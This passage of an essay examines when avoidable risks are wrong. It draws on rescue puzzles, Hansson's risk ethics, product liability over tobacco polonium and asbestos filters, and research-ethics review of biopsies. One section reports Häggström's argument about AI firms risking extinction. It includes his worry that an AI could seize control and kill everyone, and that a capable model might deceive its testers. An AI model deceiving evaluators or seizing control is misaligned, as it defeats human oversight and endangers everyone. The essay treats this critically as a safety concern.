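Joe Horton raised a puzzle in 2017 that bears on this defence. In *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, Muñoz describes it with a building about to collapse on two children. You can save one child by holding open a small escape route, or both by holding open a larger one. Either would crush both your arms. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so great, but saving only one child seems wrong because you could save the other without further injury. It seems to follow that you ought to save neither child rather than save one. That is hard to believe, since it would discourage someone who was willing to save one child from doing so.

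Horton's solution depends on what you are willing to do. If you are willing to lose your arms to save one child, you can no longer say that the sacrifice is too great, so you ought to save both children. If you are not going to save both, you ought at least to save one. In *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019), Theron Pummer points out two difficulties. First, nobody who made a sacrifice for others would ever go beyond the call of duty, because their willingness would already have made the sacrifice a duty. Second, if two people walk away from the children and only one of them had been willing to help, Horton's view implies that only that person has done wrong. This seems too lenient on the person who was never willing to help.

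Pummer thinks you ought to save both children or neither, but that if you are not going to save both, you may save one. This *conditional permission* doesn't make saving one child permissible when you could just as easily save both. Pummer supports it with a more extreme case. One button will save a hundred children, and another will save the same hundred and also keep a different child from losing a foot. Pressing either will drop you into a pit of red-hot coals, so you may refuse to press either. It would be wrong to press the first button and let the child lose a foot for no reason. But it would be absurd to tell someone who isn't going to save the foot that he must therefore let the hundred children die.

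Muñoz explains the puzzle by separating our moral reasons to do something from our prerogative to avoid large personal sacrifices. The prerogative lets you keep your arms, even though there is more reason to give them up to save a life. But if you do give them up, it doesn't let you save only one child when you could save two, because saving two requires no greater sacrifice.

The same reasoning applies to the power company. The expense and trouble of building may justify its decision not to build. But if the safer valve costs no more than the riskier one, that expense and trouble can't justify fitting the riskier one. Building with the riskier valve is then wrong, even though everyone is better off than they would be without a power station. If the safer valve costs more, the company may have some excuse, and we return to Lazar's question of whether the saving is large enough to justify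 the danger.

Pummer's view also fits the town council's position. If the company isn't going to build with the better valve, the council may accept the cheap one, as the earlier comparison of 86 with zero suggested. But the company still acts wrongly in offering it. A seller isn't entitled to make something dangerous just because people who need it will accept it that way.

Some philosophers reject the claim that saving only one child is wrong. *Something Is Okay!*, an article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, defends the view that people may do some good for others without doing as much as they could. If so, a donor may support a charity that does some good, even when another would do more with the same money. Pummer disagrees but acknowledges that the application to charity is controversial.

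Even if that article is right, it doesn't clearly help the company. A rescuer who saves only one child leaves the other in a danger he didn't create, whereas the company creates the extra danger by fitting the cheap valve. Similarly, a surgeon who volunteers on her day off may perhaps treat only one patient when she has time for two, but she must not operate with a dirty scalpel, even if the patient would have died without her.

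### Who gains and who bears the risk

So far we have treated the town as one person. Hansson describes a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefits to the whole population exceed the total health risk. The neighbours bear all the risk but get only a small share of the benefits. If only the totals count, a large enough gain to people far away can always justify the danger to the neighbours.

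Hansson proposes starting from the presumption that each person has a right not to have others expose her to risk, and then asking what can override it. The right can't be absolute, because every driver slightly increases the chance that somebody else will die. He also doesn't think we can ignore all risks below a certain probability. He draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who noted that a tradition that counts stealing a penny as a violation of rights has no principled way to set such a threshold.

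Hansson then tries several conditions for justifying a risk. If any greater benefit were enough, one person could suffer for another's gain, as in the Swedish case. If the benefit had to go to the person at risk, she could stop strangers from driving, since their journeys don't benefit her. Hansson therefore allows people to exchange risks, as drivers do when they accept the danger from each other's driving.

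The exchange can be indirect. You might live beside a factory whose product you never use, but buy something from a distant factory whose neighbours use what your local one makes. But a society could satisfy this condition even if one class did all the dangerous work and was only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while another class led protected lives. To rule this out, Hansson proposes that people may expose someone to a risk only within a wider arrangement for sharing risks that leaves her better off and gives her a fair share of the advantages.

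The cheap valve might satisfy even this condition. If every household got the same amount of electricity and faced the same danger, the arrangement would be equitable even though the risk was useless, and every household would be better off than with no power station. Hansson calls his proposal preliminary, and one could add that the system must not contain easily removable risks, which would bring back the requirement of necessity.

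Risks that benefit nobody at all are probably rare, because people seldom add danger for no reason. The van driver gets home earlier, and the power company keeps the money it saves on the valve. An added risk can therefore benefit the person who adds it while doing nothing for the people it endangers. When such a person says that the benefits exceed the risks, he may be counting benefits that those people don't receive.

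Compensation can change this. In the example where the valve gave the company an expected gain of 4.65 units and the town an expected loss of 4, the company could pay the town 4.3, leaving both better off in expectation. If the company refuses to pay but still appeals to the larger total, it is asking the town to accept danger for the company's profit. Payment would not resolve every objection, though, because the council might spend the money on a park while the families next to the power station bore most of the danger.

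Contractualists try to avoid such problems by comparing people's complaints one at a time. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. A resident could reasonably reject a principle that let companies fit dangerous valves to save a little money, because her complaint that she might die is stronger than the company's complaint that it would have to buy a better valve.

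It can matter whether we consider people's complaints before or after the harm occurs. Suppose a council saves each of a million residents 50 pence by buying weak railings that will probably kill one of them. Beforehand, each resident gets 50 pence in return for about a one-in-a-million chance of death, and some might think that a fair trade. Afterwards, the victim's family could say that she died to save everyone else 50 pence. If the weak railings cost as much as strong ones, the timing makes no difference, because nobody gains anything that could answer the family's complaint.

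### What consent can settle

Suppose an adult knows that a cigar contains uranium, understands how much more dangerous that makes it, and wants to smoke it alone. If he cares only about taste and health, he is making a foolish choice, but people are generally free to make foolish choices about their own lives. He may also care about something else, such as the cigar's weight, in which case the uranium isn't quite gratuitous for him. A seller who hid the uranium would take this choice away from him.

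A person who consents to a risk gives up only his own complaint about it. If he smokes in a railway carriage, the other passengers haven't agreed to the risk, and his willingness to die can't make up for that. Consent also covers only the risks a person has agreed to. A patient who agrees to an anaesthetic accepts its dangers, but not the danger of a dirty needle. Likewise, welcoming a technology doesn't mean accepting every danger its makers choose to add.

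An arrangement can be unfair even when everyone at risk consents. Muñoz discusses another of Horton's cases, in which a stranger named Bob needs $1,000 to save his eyesight. You offer him the money only if he works in your sweatshop for 100 days, 16 hours a day. Bob is eager to accept because losing his sight would be worse. Yet it seems wrong to take advantage of him this way, even though you may have had no duty to give him the money. A worker is in a similar position if he accepts the only job in his village, at a saw with no guard, when his employer could add one for a few pounds.

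Large projects can't get everyone's consent. Hansson points out that if each person's actual consent were necessary, one person could stop another from driving through their town or heating a house with coal. We could ask instead what people *would* agree to under suitable conditions. But people have different ways of deciding under risk, and Hansson doubts that anyone has shown they would reach agreement.

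These difficulties are much smaller when the risk is gratuitous. If everyone could veto risks that contributed nothing, no useful project would have to stop, because it could go ahead without them. Hypothetical agreement is also easier to reach. The cautious man and the man who likes risk wanted different gains in return for an added risk, but neither would accept one for nothing. People would still disagree about which risks are gratuitous, as they do over self-improving AI.

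### Risking everyone's lives

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, applies several of these ideas to AI companies. He asks the reader to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close family members as a bridge ahead begins to open. The driver offers to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that would kill everyone in the car. Häggström thinks any sane passenger would decline.

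Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5 when Häggström wrote the essay in August 2025. He thinks releasing ever more capable models benefits millions of customers but brings some chance that an AI will take control of the world and perhaps kill everyone. He thinks Altman has a greater obligation to show restraint than the taxi driver does, because nobody knows the probability of disaster from AI, the stakes are far higher, and the driver at least asks his passengers.

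The higher stakes don't so clearly favor one side, because the possible benefits are greater too. The taxi case is easy partly because the jump would save the passengers only five minutes. If one of them were bleeding to death, the jump might be her best chance of survival, and the others might reasonably tell the driver to try it. Häggström's comparison therefore works best against risks that developers take to finish sooner. Someone who believes that a delay would lead to many deaths will think his comparison leaves out the people who would die waiting.

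Häggström also considers how small the risk would have to be to be acceptable. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He takes that number very seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss leads towards the problems of Pascal's Wager. Counting the 10 quadrillion people who might live in the future, the same chance would amount to 10 billion expected deaths. He considers that argument an impractical detour when the people alive now are already in danger.

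The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that people name their "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction they would accept from AI development. His own is 2%. He argues that humanity already faces other threats and that AI might save us from them. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

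Another limitation of a Faust parameter is that it only tests whether a risk is proportionate to the benefit. Someone might accept a 2% risk of extinction if the alternative were to give up everything AI could bring. That wouldn't give them any reason to accept 2% if a slightly slower route to the same benefits carried a 1% risk. Even a person with a very high Faust parameter should want developers to avoid unnecessary risks.

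Humanity's survival after OpenAI released GPT-5 doesn't show that the release was an acceptable risk. Hansson rejects the view that a decision is right if it turns out well, because people need guidance before they know the outcome. Under that view, the engineer who left the weak bridge unreinforced would have acted rightly if it happened to hold. Häggström recalls that some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and found this very unlikely, but wrote that further work was highly desirable. The people in charge went ahead with the first test in July 1945 without knowing, as we do now, that the atmosphere couldn't have ignited.

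Häggström puts the present risk from AI in double-digit percentages, which many people would dispute, but his argument about the burden of proof doesn't depend on that estimate. He says developers should show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model, and that their current tests can't do this, partly because a sufficiently capable model might deceive the people testing it. He doesn't demand proof that the risk is zero, which would be unreasonable. It seems fairer to place the burden on a company that has chosen to endanger others and knows most about its own product than on people who have never seen the model.

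The companies' leaders also can't easily say that they were unaware of the danger. Häggström notes that Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both signed an open letter about extinction from AI in May 2023, and that Amodei put the risk of disaster at 10 to 25% that year. They therefore differ from the defender who had no way of knowing about the hidden button. But being aware of the danger doesn't mean they knew of a safer route. To show that the risk was unnecessary, a critic also has to identify a safer alternative that the companies could have taken.

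Häggström agrees that the medical model of consent won't work, because giving each of 8 billion people a veto would halt technological progress. He calls instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. A majority can't waive a minority's complaint the way a smoker can waive his own. But an informed vote would at least give the people at risk some say, which they don't get when a company decides alone.

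Häggström lists "if we don't do it, then someone else will" among the likely motives of AI companies, and says that explaining behaviour doesn't excuse it. Lazar describes a case that helps to assess this motive as an excuse. Three people each face a different attacker. Each can survive alone by killing his own attacker, but together they could subdue all three attackers without killing anyone. If each reasonably expects the other two to shoot, each may satisfy the necessity requirement by shooting too. Yet Lazar says that if they form the right kind of group, they have acted wrongly as a group, because three people have died needlessly.

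Lazar is writing about armies, and he thinks a random collection of individuals has a weaker duty to coordinate. Competing AI companies fall between these two cases, so his argument doesn't transfer to them directly. They know one another's plans fairly well, and some of their leaders have publicly asked for a way to slow down together. Each company might be right that it can't remove the danger alone, while all of them share responsibility for failing to try together.

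## How does the law treat a dangerous product made more dangerous than it need be?

Someone injured by a needlessly dangerous product can sue the company. American courts have heard many such cases about products that are dangerous even when well made, and they have had to work out how to make a company pay damages for selling bad tobacco without making it pay for selling tobacco at all.

### Good tobacco and bad tobacco

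Under section 402A of the second Restatement of Torts (1965), a company that sells a defective and unreasonably dangerous product must pay for the injuries it causes, even if the company took every possible care. Restatements are summaries of American law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts are free to ignore them, but many followed section 402A.

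InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness* reproduces the official comments on the section, including comment i, which concerns products that nobody can make entirely safe. Good whiskey isn't unreasonably dangerous just because it makes some people drunk, but whiskey containing a dangerous amount of fusel oil is. Butter isn't defective just because it can contribute to heart attacks, but it is if it's contaminated with poisonous fish oil. Good tobacco isn't defective just because smoking is harmful, but tobacco containing "something like marijuana" may be.

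The uranium cigar seems to belong with the bad whiskey. But a court that follows comment i reaches that result by asking how dangerous an ordinary buyer would expect the product to be, not whether the company could have removed the danger. If newspapers had reported for years that a certain brand contained uranium, the company could argue that its cigars were no more dangerous than buyers expected, even though the uranium was useless.

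Comment k covers products that nobody yet knows how to make safe. Its main example is the rabies vaccine (text reproduced in LSU Law Center, *Comment k*, 2002). The vaccine of that time quite often had very serious effects, but rabies itself led to a dreadful death, so selling the vaccine was justified despite the high risk. The risk of the anaesthetic in heart surgery is justified in the same way. The comment protects only a maker who prepares the vaccine properly and supplies proper directions and a warning, so a batch with lead in it would not qualify. And because the comment refers to the present state of human knowledge, a danger that was once unavoidable can become avoidable when somebody invents a safer vaccine.

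### A reasonable alternative design

The third Restatement, from 1997, deals with avoidability directly. It divides defects into three kinds. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, a design defect if the design itself is needlessly dangerous, and a warning defect if better instructions would have reduced the danger. If a factory worker accidentally drops uranium into one cigar, that cigar has a manufacturing defect, and the company is liable however careful it was. If the uranium is part of the intended design, the smoker has to argue that the design is defective.

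Under section 2(b), he would have to establish several things:

1. The company could have foreseen the risk.
2. A different design would have reduced or avoided it.
3. That design was a reasonable one, taking into account matters such as its cost and how well the product would still work.
4. The seller, or someone earlier in the chain of supply, could have adopted it.
5. Without it, the product was not reasonably safe.

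The plaintiff would also have to show that the defect caused his illness. With the uranium cigar, he could easily prove everything except causation, because the alternative design is the same cigar without the uranium.

This is close to the marginal comparison, so the tobacco company can't defend its recipe by pointing to the pleasure of smoking. But the smoker has to prove his case, whereas Häggström wants AI developers to show that their models are safe before releasing them.

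A smoker who sues over a *plain* cigar has a much harder task, because he usually needs to describe a safer cigar for the court to compare it with. The third Restatement's comments note that courts have generally refused to hold companies liable just for selling a widely used kind of product, such as alcohol, firearms or above-ground swimming pools, even if it is very dangerous. Courts have preferred to let legislatures and government agencies decide whether people should be able to buy such products at all.

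The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* describes a possible exception to the usual requirement that a plaintiff show a safer design was available. In its example, a man gives his boss a novelty cigar that explodes and sets fire to the boss's beard. A court might hold the maker liable even if no safer design would work as well as a prank, because the cigar is so dangerous and so nearly useless that no one should have sold it. The Restatement presents this as a rule that a court might recognise, not as settled law. The rule could matter if a company sold uranium cigars as novelties and claimed that a plain cigar was no substitute.

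The American Law Institute replaced section 402A with its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, but not all states followed. Alyssa Clune reports in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (2024) that about half the states have dropped or restricted the test based on buyers' expectations in favour of weighing a product's risks against its usefulness. The same cigar could therefore be defective for different reasons in different states.

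### Dangerous but not defective

Cigarette companies have relied heavily on the difference between a dangerous product and a defective one. *Consumer acceptable risk* (Cummings, Brown and Douglas, 2006) examined the companies' opening statements in four American lawsuits from 1999 to 2002, two of them class actions. The plaintiffs argued that cigarettes were defective and that the companies could and should have made them less hazardous. In each case the companies said much the same thing, that smoking was risky but they had done nothing to make it riskier, had not kept anyone from quitting, and had spent a great deal to make the safest cigarette smokers would accept.

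In this report's terms, the companies were claiming that cigarettes carried no added risk, because they had already adopted every safer design that smokers would buy. That description doesn't fit the 13 billion cigarettes with asbestos in their filters that Lorillard made from 1952 to 1956. Zagà, Lygidakis and colleagues (2011) report in *Polonium and Lung Cancer* that a person who smoked a pack a day could inhale more than 131 million asbestos fibres in a year. Lorillard was competing to offer a safer filter, so it presumably didn't think of the asbestos as an added danger. But the filter could have been made without asbestos, so this is the closest case in the history of tobacco to putting uranium in a cigar.

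Cummings and colleagues suggest a different reply for plaintiffs. They argue that the companies' design changes discouraged smokers from quitting by making smoking more acceptable to them. On this view, the low-tar cigarette, which the companies presented as the safer alternative, kept people smoking who would otherwise have quit. All three have worked for smokers' lawyers or as witnesses against the companies, so they have a side in the dispute.

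As the reply suggests, comparing designs on paper can't show how much danger a design removes unless we also know how people will use it. Zagà and colleagues note that smokers often inhale smoke from filtered cigarettes more deeply, which carries the carcinogens further into their lungs. They also cite studies that found less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered cigarettes, so the filters may have helped overall.

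Other plaintiffs avoided the question of design. According to Givelber (1998), the fundamental claim in lawsuits brought by American states was that the tobacco companies had profited from an inherently dangerous product and ought to pay for the medical care of the people it injured. That claim objects to cigarettes in general, and the third Restatement leaves such complaints to legislatures. The states and the companies settled in 1998, so these suits did not produce a ruling on whether a well-made cigarette could be defective.

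### Banning the addition and allowing the product

A legislature can forbid a dangerous addition before anybody is hurt. Article 7(9) of the European Union's 2014 Tobacco Products Directive requires member states to ban tobacco products with additives in quantities that make them more toxic, more addictive or more likely to cause cancer "to a significant or measureable degree". Member states must base this judgement on scientific evidence and consider the product as people consume it, so an additive that becomes harmful only when it burns still counts.

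Paragraph 9 gives a company no opportunity to argue that its additive is pleasant enough to be worth the danger. Under the directive, governments may not ban additives that are essential for making tobacco products, such as sugar to replace what the leaf loses in curing, unless they measurably raise the product's toxicity. An additive that does so loses this protection even if the company cannot make its cigarettes without it.

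The directive also makes companies produce some of the evidence that an injured smoker in an American court has to find for himself. The European Commission keeps a priority list of commonly used additives that may be harmful, which had to start with at least 15. Companies that use one of them in cigarettes or rolling tobacco must study whether it adds to toxicity, including by interacting with other ingredients, and report within 18 months of its listing.

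The directive has exceptions, but they don't cover the uranium cigar. In the consolidated text of October 2023, cigars and some other products are exempt from the bans on flavours but not from the toxicity rule in paragraph 9, so a cigar may contain vanilla but not a measurably toxic additive. A 2022 EU amendment narrowed the exemption by extending the flavour bans to heated tobacco, and left the toxicity rule unchanged. Two companies challenged the amendment's validity in the Irish courts, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice, where an adviser to the court gave his view in the *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou* (2025).

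The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international standards for radiation safety, has a rule that fits the uranium cigar even better. The IAEA's *Justification of Practices Including Non Medical Human Imaging* gives the general principle that activities involving radiation risks "must yield an overall benefit". Paragraph 3.17 of the agency's basic safety standards, GSR Part 3, guards against applying this principle carelessly and making the package-deal mistake. It treats deliberately adding radioactive substances to goods that people eat or inhale as unjustified, whatever benefits the maker claims. Justified medical uses are an exception. A patient with thyroid cancer may swallow radioactive iodine, but the treatment wouldn't work without the radioactivity.

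The IAEA's 2014 radiation safety standards, GSR Part 3, can bind a manufacturer only after a country writes them into its own law. The UK, for example, has a separate regulation on adding radioactive substances to toys, personal ornaments or cosmetics (UK Government, 2004).

### The polonium already in tobacco

Tobacco contains radioactive lead-210 and polonium-210, though nobody adds them on purpose. Uranium in soil and rock decays by stages into radon, a gas that escapes into the air and decays into lead-210 and then polonium-210. Dust carries both onto tobacco leaves, where they stick to thousands of tiny hairs. The plant also takes some up through its roots, particularly if the grower has used phosphate fertiliser, which can contain radium.

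According to Scientific American's *Radioactive Smoke*, the Harvard radiochemist Vilma Hunt discovered in 1964 that the polonium in tobacco reaches smokers. She tested a colleague's cigarette ash and found no polonium in it. She realised that burning tobacco is hot enough to vaporise polonium, so it must have gone into the smoke.

It is uncertain how much of the polonium in tobacco comes from fertiliser. In a 1966 experiment by two US government agencies, tobacco grown with commercial fertiliser had nearly seven times as much polonium in its leaves as tobacco grown with a purified version. Zagà and colleagues report that American tobacco is about 5.5 times as radioactive as Indian tobacco, which they put down to fertiliser. But *210Po and 210Pb content in the smoke of Heated Tobacco Products*, a 2022 study, attributes most of the radioactivity to radon products that settle on the leaves and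 a smaller part to uptake through the roots. Both explanations could be right if, as one scientist suggested in 1974, fertilised soil gives off extra radon whose products then settle on the crop. Any polonium from fertiliser is a danger that growers add, in return for better harvests, to the one already present from ordinary air.

The cigarette companies knew about polonium early on. Lawsuits made their internal documents public, and several groups of researchers have searched them. In *Waking a Sleeping Giant*, Muggli, Ebbert and colleagues (2008) found that the companies had known for more than 40 years and had suppressed their own research to avoid drawing attention to the polonium. In 1978 Philip Morris was considering whether to let its researchers publish a paper on the subject, and it refused on the advice of its lawyers. Karagueuzian, White and colleagues (2012) later searched the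 documents for *Cigarette Smoke Radioactivity and Lung Cancer Risk* and dated the companies' knowledge to 1959, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tobacco Companies Knew of Radiation in Cigarettes, Covered It Up*.

Researchers disagree about whether the companies could have removed the polonium. Muggli and colleagues write that they tried and failed. The Independent's *Tobacco firms kept quiet on polonium role in cigarettes* reports that washing the leaves worked only partly, and that attempts to develop a filter and to modify the plant genetically failed. Yet Science News' *Radioactive cigarettes* quotes two health physicists who say that a suitable filter had been available for more than 40 years. Cancer Research UK's *Tobacco firms have failed to act on radioactivity in cigarettes* (2012) describes an industry that adamantly resisted removing polonium, which is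 hard to reconcile with the account that it tried for years. Perhaps the companies' scientists looked for solutions and their managers declined to use them.

A large reduction in polonium seems plausible, though complete removal may not have been possible. Scientific American cites a government scientist's 1975 estimate that treating fertiliser could easily remove 30 to 50% of the polonium in it and that washing could eliminate another 25%. The magazine concludes that a filter could have removed nearly all the rest. That filter would have had to be much better than ordinary ones, which reduce the radioactivity by only 4.6% on average, according to Zagà and colleagues.

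### How many deaths, and why nobody acted

Estimates of the harm differ greatly. The last column of this table expresses each one as a rough share of the lung cancers that smoking causes.

| Source | Estimate for polonium | Share of smokers' lung cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Muggli and colleagues | 11,700 deaths a year worldwide | about 1% |
| Scientific American | several thousand deaths a year in the US | 2% |
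| Zagà and colleagues | 4 cases a year per 10,000 smokers | about 16% (in Italy) |
| Karagueuzian and colleagues | 120 to 138 deaths per 1,000 smokers | at least 60% |

The first figure comes from the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Study Finds Tobacco Companies Hid Data About Radioactive Material in Cigarettes* (2008). The summary published by the Institut National du Cancer (2011) gives the last figure as deaths *per year*, which can't be right, because polonium alone would then kill more than a tenth of all regular smokers annually. The 60% is based on reading it as deaths over a lifetime. Even that is hard to believe, since fewer than 20% of smokers get lung cancer from any cause and, according to Scientific American, most experts would probably name other chemicals in smoke as the main carcinogens.

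The dose is uncertain too. Zagà and colleagues cite one estimate that 25 years of smoking exposes parts of the airways to 2 sieverts (a unit of radiation dose) and another that puts it as high as 10 for someone who smokes two packs a day. They also equate smoking a pack a day with having 300 chest X-rays a year, but by their own figures the yearly dose from smoking is eight or nine times the dose from 300 X-rays. Polonium collects where the airways branch, so the estimate depends heavily on whether one measures the dose to those spots or averages it over the lungs.

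Polonium may also do more damage when combined with the other carcinogens in smoke. If some cancers need both, removing polonium alone would prevent them, so its separate share of deaths would understate how many its removal could avoid. Even the lowest estimate in the table is thousands of deaths a year.

The companies' reasons for not acting are easier to establish than the death toll. According to an R. J. Reynolds memo quoted in Scientific American, removing the substances would bring "no commercial advantage". A company could hardly have advertised less radioactive cigarettes without telling smokers that cigarettes were radioactive. Changing the fertiliser would also have cost money. Zagà and colleagues found in the industry's documents that a recommendation to use ammonium phosphate instead of calcium phosphate had been dismissed as "an expensive point". The power company had a similar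 reason for fitting the cheap valve.

Karagueuzian and colleagues report a different kind of reason for leaving polonium in tobacco. The industry learned in 1980 that washing the leaves in acid removed polonium very effectively, but the acid would also have changed the nicotine into a form that reaches the brain less easily, depriving smokers of the instant kick they wanted. The researchers argue that the risk is serious enough to justify removing the polonium. Karagueuzian told Medical Xpress (2011) that the US Food and Drug Administration, which gained power over tobacco in 2009, should consider making the removal a top priority.

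The rules against dangerous additions probably don't cover polonium. It gets into tobacco from dust and fertiliser, so it is hard to call it an additive under the EU directive, and growers spread phosphate to feed their plants, not to add radioactivity. A company that added the same amount of polonium to a cigarette without any would break the IAEA's rule, and the EU's too if the increase in toxicity were measurable, but a company can sell an equally dangerous cigarette without breaking either rule if it only leaves the polonium in.

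A smoker could try suing instead, arguing that he knew cigarettes were harmful but not that they were radioactive. In a 1989 case excerpted by the legal research service Alexi, a California court considered a statute that protected makers of products that ordinary consumers knew to be unsafe. The court thought that evidence of "unknown dangerous elements" could possibly support a claim despite the statute. But the smoker would normally also have to show that the polonium probably caused his cancer. If polonium causes 2% of smokers' lung cancers, it probably didn't cause his, and every other smoker who sues will have the same difficulty. Thousands of people could die each year from an avoidable danger without any of their families being able to prove it in court.

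### When is it still the same product?

Whether the polonium counts as an avoidable risk also depends on how a cigarette is defined, which better evidence about deaths wouldn't settle. An acid-washed cigarette is a safer cigarette if the product is defined as a way of smoking tobacco, but if it is defined as a way of getting a quick dose of nicotine, the wash spoils it, and the polonium that only this wash could remove becomes part of the baseline risk.

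American courts have disagreed on this question. In *Adamo v. Brown & Williamson* (2008), New York's highest court rejected a claim that tobacco companies should have sold only light cigarettes, because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that smokers would find them as satisfying as regular ones. In *Evans v. Lorillard* (2013), the highest court in Massachusetts judged the alternative from the point of view of a rational, informed person whose freedom to choose was not substantially impaired by addiction. Under that test, a cigarette with too little nicotine to be addictive could count as a safer design even if addicted smokers would hate it.

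The New York approach respects what smokers want, and Ausness lists personal autonomy and consumer choice among the interests that can sometimes prevail over safety in product liability law. But the companies helped create that preference by selling an addictive product. Suppose that the uranium in a cigar were itself addictive. After a few years, smokers would find plain cigars unsatisfying, and the company could say that a cigar without uranium was a different product. If the court accepted this, the company would have made the added risk unavoidable by addicting its customers to uranium.

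The Massachusetts approach avoids this result, but the court then has to decide which of a smoker's wishes to count. A rational person who had never smoked might not want any cigarette. If a judge judged cigarettes by what that person would want, the safest alternative to a cigarette would be no cigarette, and the judge would be deciding whether people should be able to buy cigarettes at all. Courts have usually left that decision to legislatures.

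## How do medical research and safety regulation test whether a risk is needed?

Research ethics committees and safety regulators have to judge dangers before any harm happens, whereas someone who falls ill from a uranium cigar can sue only afterward. A committee can tell researchers to leave a procedure out of a study, and a regulator can tell a power company to fit a better valve, so both need a way to tell which risks are unnecessary.

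### The package deal

Doctors testing a new treatment nearly always do some things to their patients that aren't meant to make them better. They may take extra blood or repeat a scan to learn something that will help other people later. For many years, the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, a leading international code of research ethics, nevertheless classified whole studies as therapeutic or non-therapeutic, with more permissive standards for therapeutic ones.

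This sorting encourages a mistake that Robert Levine, a professor of medicine at Yale, named the "fallacy of the package deal" (Levine, 2002, *International Codes of Research Ethics*). If researchers intend any part of a study to help the patient, reviewers class the whole study as therapeutic and treat the parts that can't help the patient as leniently as the part that might.

In some trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots, researchers repeatedly threaded a catheter towards the heart to X-ray its arteries, though the patients medically needed this only once. Levine gave more examples in a session of the US President's Council on Bioethics, published as *Children and Clinical Research*. Researchers testing ulcer drugs put a camera into patients' stomachs every week to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the ulcers were shrinking. Others took liver biopsies from patients on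 a placebo, purely so that nobody could tell who was getting the real drug.

Levine objects that reviewers accepted the danger because the drug might help, which doesn't justify putting a needle into the liver of someone who isn't getting the drug. He doesn't claim that any of this was unethical. Keeping a trial blind stops people's hopes from biasing the results, and that might be worth some danger.

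Judging studies as a whole also led to the opposite mistake. The 1996 version of the Declaration allowed non-therapeutic research only on healthy volunteers or patients whose illness was unrelated to the study. Read literally, this rule let a researcher study the chemistry of depression in people with arthritis but not in people with depression.

American regulators switched to judging individual procedures in the early 1980s, but the subtitles in their rules on research with children still described whole studies as offering a benefit. Levine complained that too many reviewers seemed to have read only the subtitles.

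### One drug and one biopsy

Imagine a trial of a new drug for a serious liver disease. Early results suggest that it may cure more patients than the usual treatment, but specialists disagree about whether to trust them. The researchers also want to take a small piece of each patient's liver with a needle, to see how the drug works. The biopsy causes serious bleeding in 1 patient in 500, and its result won't affect anybody's treatment. (I.e. the patient gains nothing from it. The figures are invented.)

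If the optimists are right about the drug, 100 more of every 1,000 patients who take it will recover, while 2 will bleed from the biopsy. Without the biopsy, the same 100 would recover and nobody would bleed from it. Someone who judges the trial as a whole would still approve it, because it has fifty extra recoveries for each injury.

Component analysis, which Charles Weijer and Paul Miller developed, avoids this mistake by judging each procedure separately. In *The ethical analysis of risk in intensive care unit research*, Weijer (2004) explains that the committee first asks which procedures have "therapeutic warrant", meaning evidence that they may benefit the patient. The drug has it, so the committee checks for clinical equipoise, which is honest disagreement among expert practitioners about which treatment is better. Because the specialists disagree, a patient receives competent care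 with either treatment, and the drug passes.

The biopsy isn't expected to benefit the patients, so the drug's possible benefits can't justify it. The committee asks whether the researchers could answer their question without it. If a blood test would work as well, the committee rejects the biopsy, however valuable the trial is. If the biopsy is needed, the committee looks for ways to reduce its risk. Some patients may need a biopsy for their own care, and the researchers could take their sample then. The researchers may also need samples from only 50 patients instead of 500, which would cut the expected number of serious bleeds from 1 to 0.1.

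The committee also has to decide whether the knowledge is worth the danger that remains. If the patients are children or can't consent for some other reason, the danger must also be no more than slightly above the risks of daily life, which would probably rule out a 1-in-500 chance of serious bleeding. The trial can go ahead only if both the drug and the biopsy pass.

David Wendler and Franklin Miller (a different Miller) proposed a rival procedure, the net risks test, which doesn't sort procedures into two kinds. According to Wendler and Miller, in *Assessing research risks systematically*, the committee should have the researchers reduce the risks of every procedure as far as sound science allows, and then go through three steps:

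1. Compare each procedure with the alternatives available to the patient, including not having it. A procedure poses a net risk if it offers the patient a worse balance of risk and benefit than one of those alternatives.
2. Ask whether each net risk is low enough, and whether the knowledge gained from that procedure justifies it.
3. Add up the net risks of the whole study and make sure that the total isn't excessive.

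If the new drug looks at least as good for patients as the usual treatment, it poses no net risk, even if it has serious side effects. The alternative to the biopsy is no biopsy, so the whole 1-in-500 chance of bleeding is a net risk. The third step matters if the researchers also plan a dozen scans and blood samples, each of which looks harmless on its own.

Both procedures make the committee consider who benefits. The patient bears the risk of the biopsy, while future patients benefit from whatever the researchers learn. The package deal hides this because the patient seems to be taking that risk to be cured herself.

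American federal rules also separate needless risks from excessive ones. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for IRB approval of research* (2020) requires a committee to make sure that researchers have minimised the risks by using procedures that fit a sound research design and "do not unnecessarily expose subjects to risk". Where appropriate, they should use procedures that the patients are already having. *Ways to minimize human subjects research risk*, from Teachers College, Columbia University, explains that the remaining risks must also be reasonable in relation to any benefits to the patients and the importance of the knowledge. A biopsy that a blood test could replace fails the first requirement, even if the expected benefits far outweigh its risks.

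The FDA's *Considerations for Including Tissue Biopsies in Clinical Trials* (2025), a nonbinding draft, recommends making a biopsy optional if researchers will use the result only for a trial's less important secondary measurements, according to CancerNetwork's *FDA Issues Guidance Considerations for Tissue Biopsies in Clinical Trials*. A patient could then refuse the biopsy and still take the drug.

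### What splitting a study can miss

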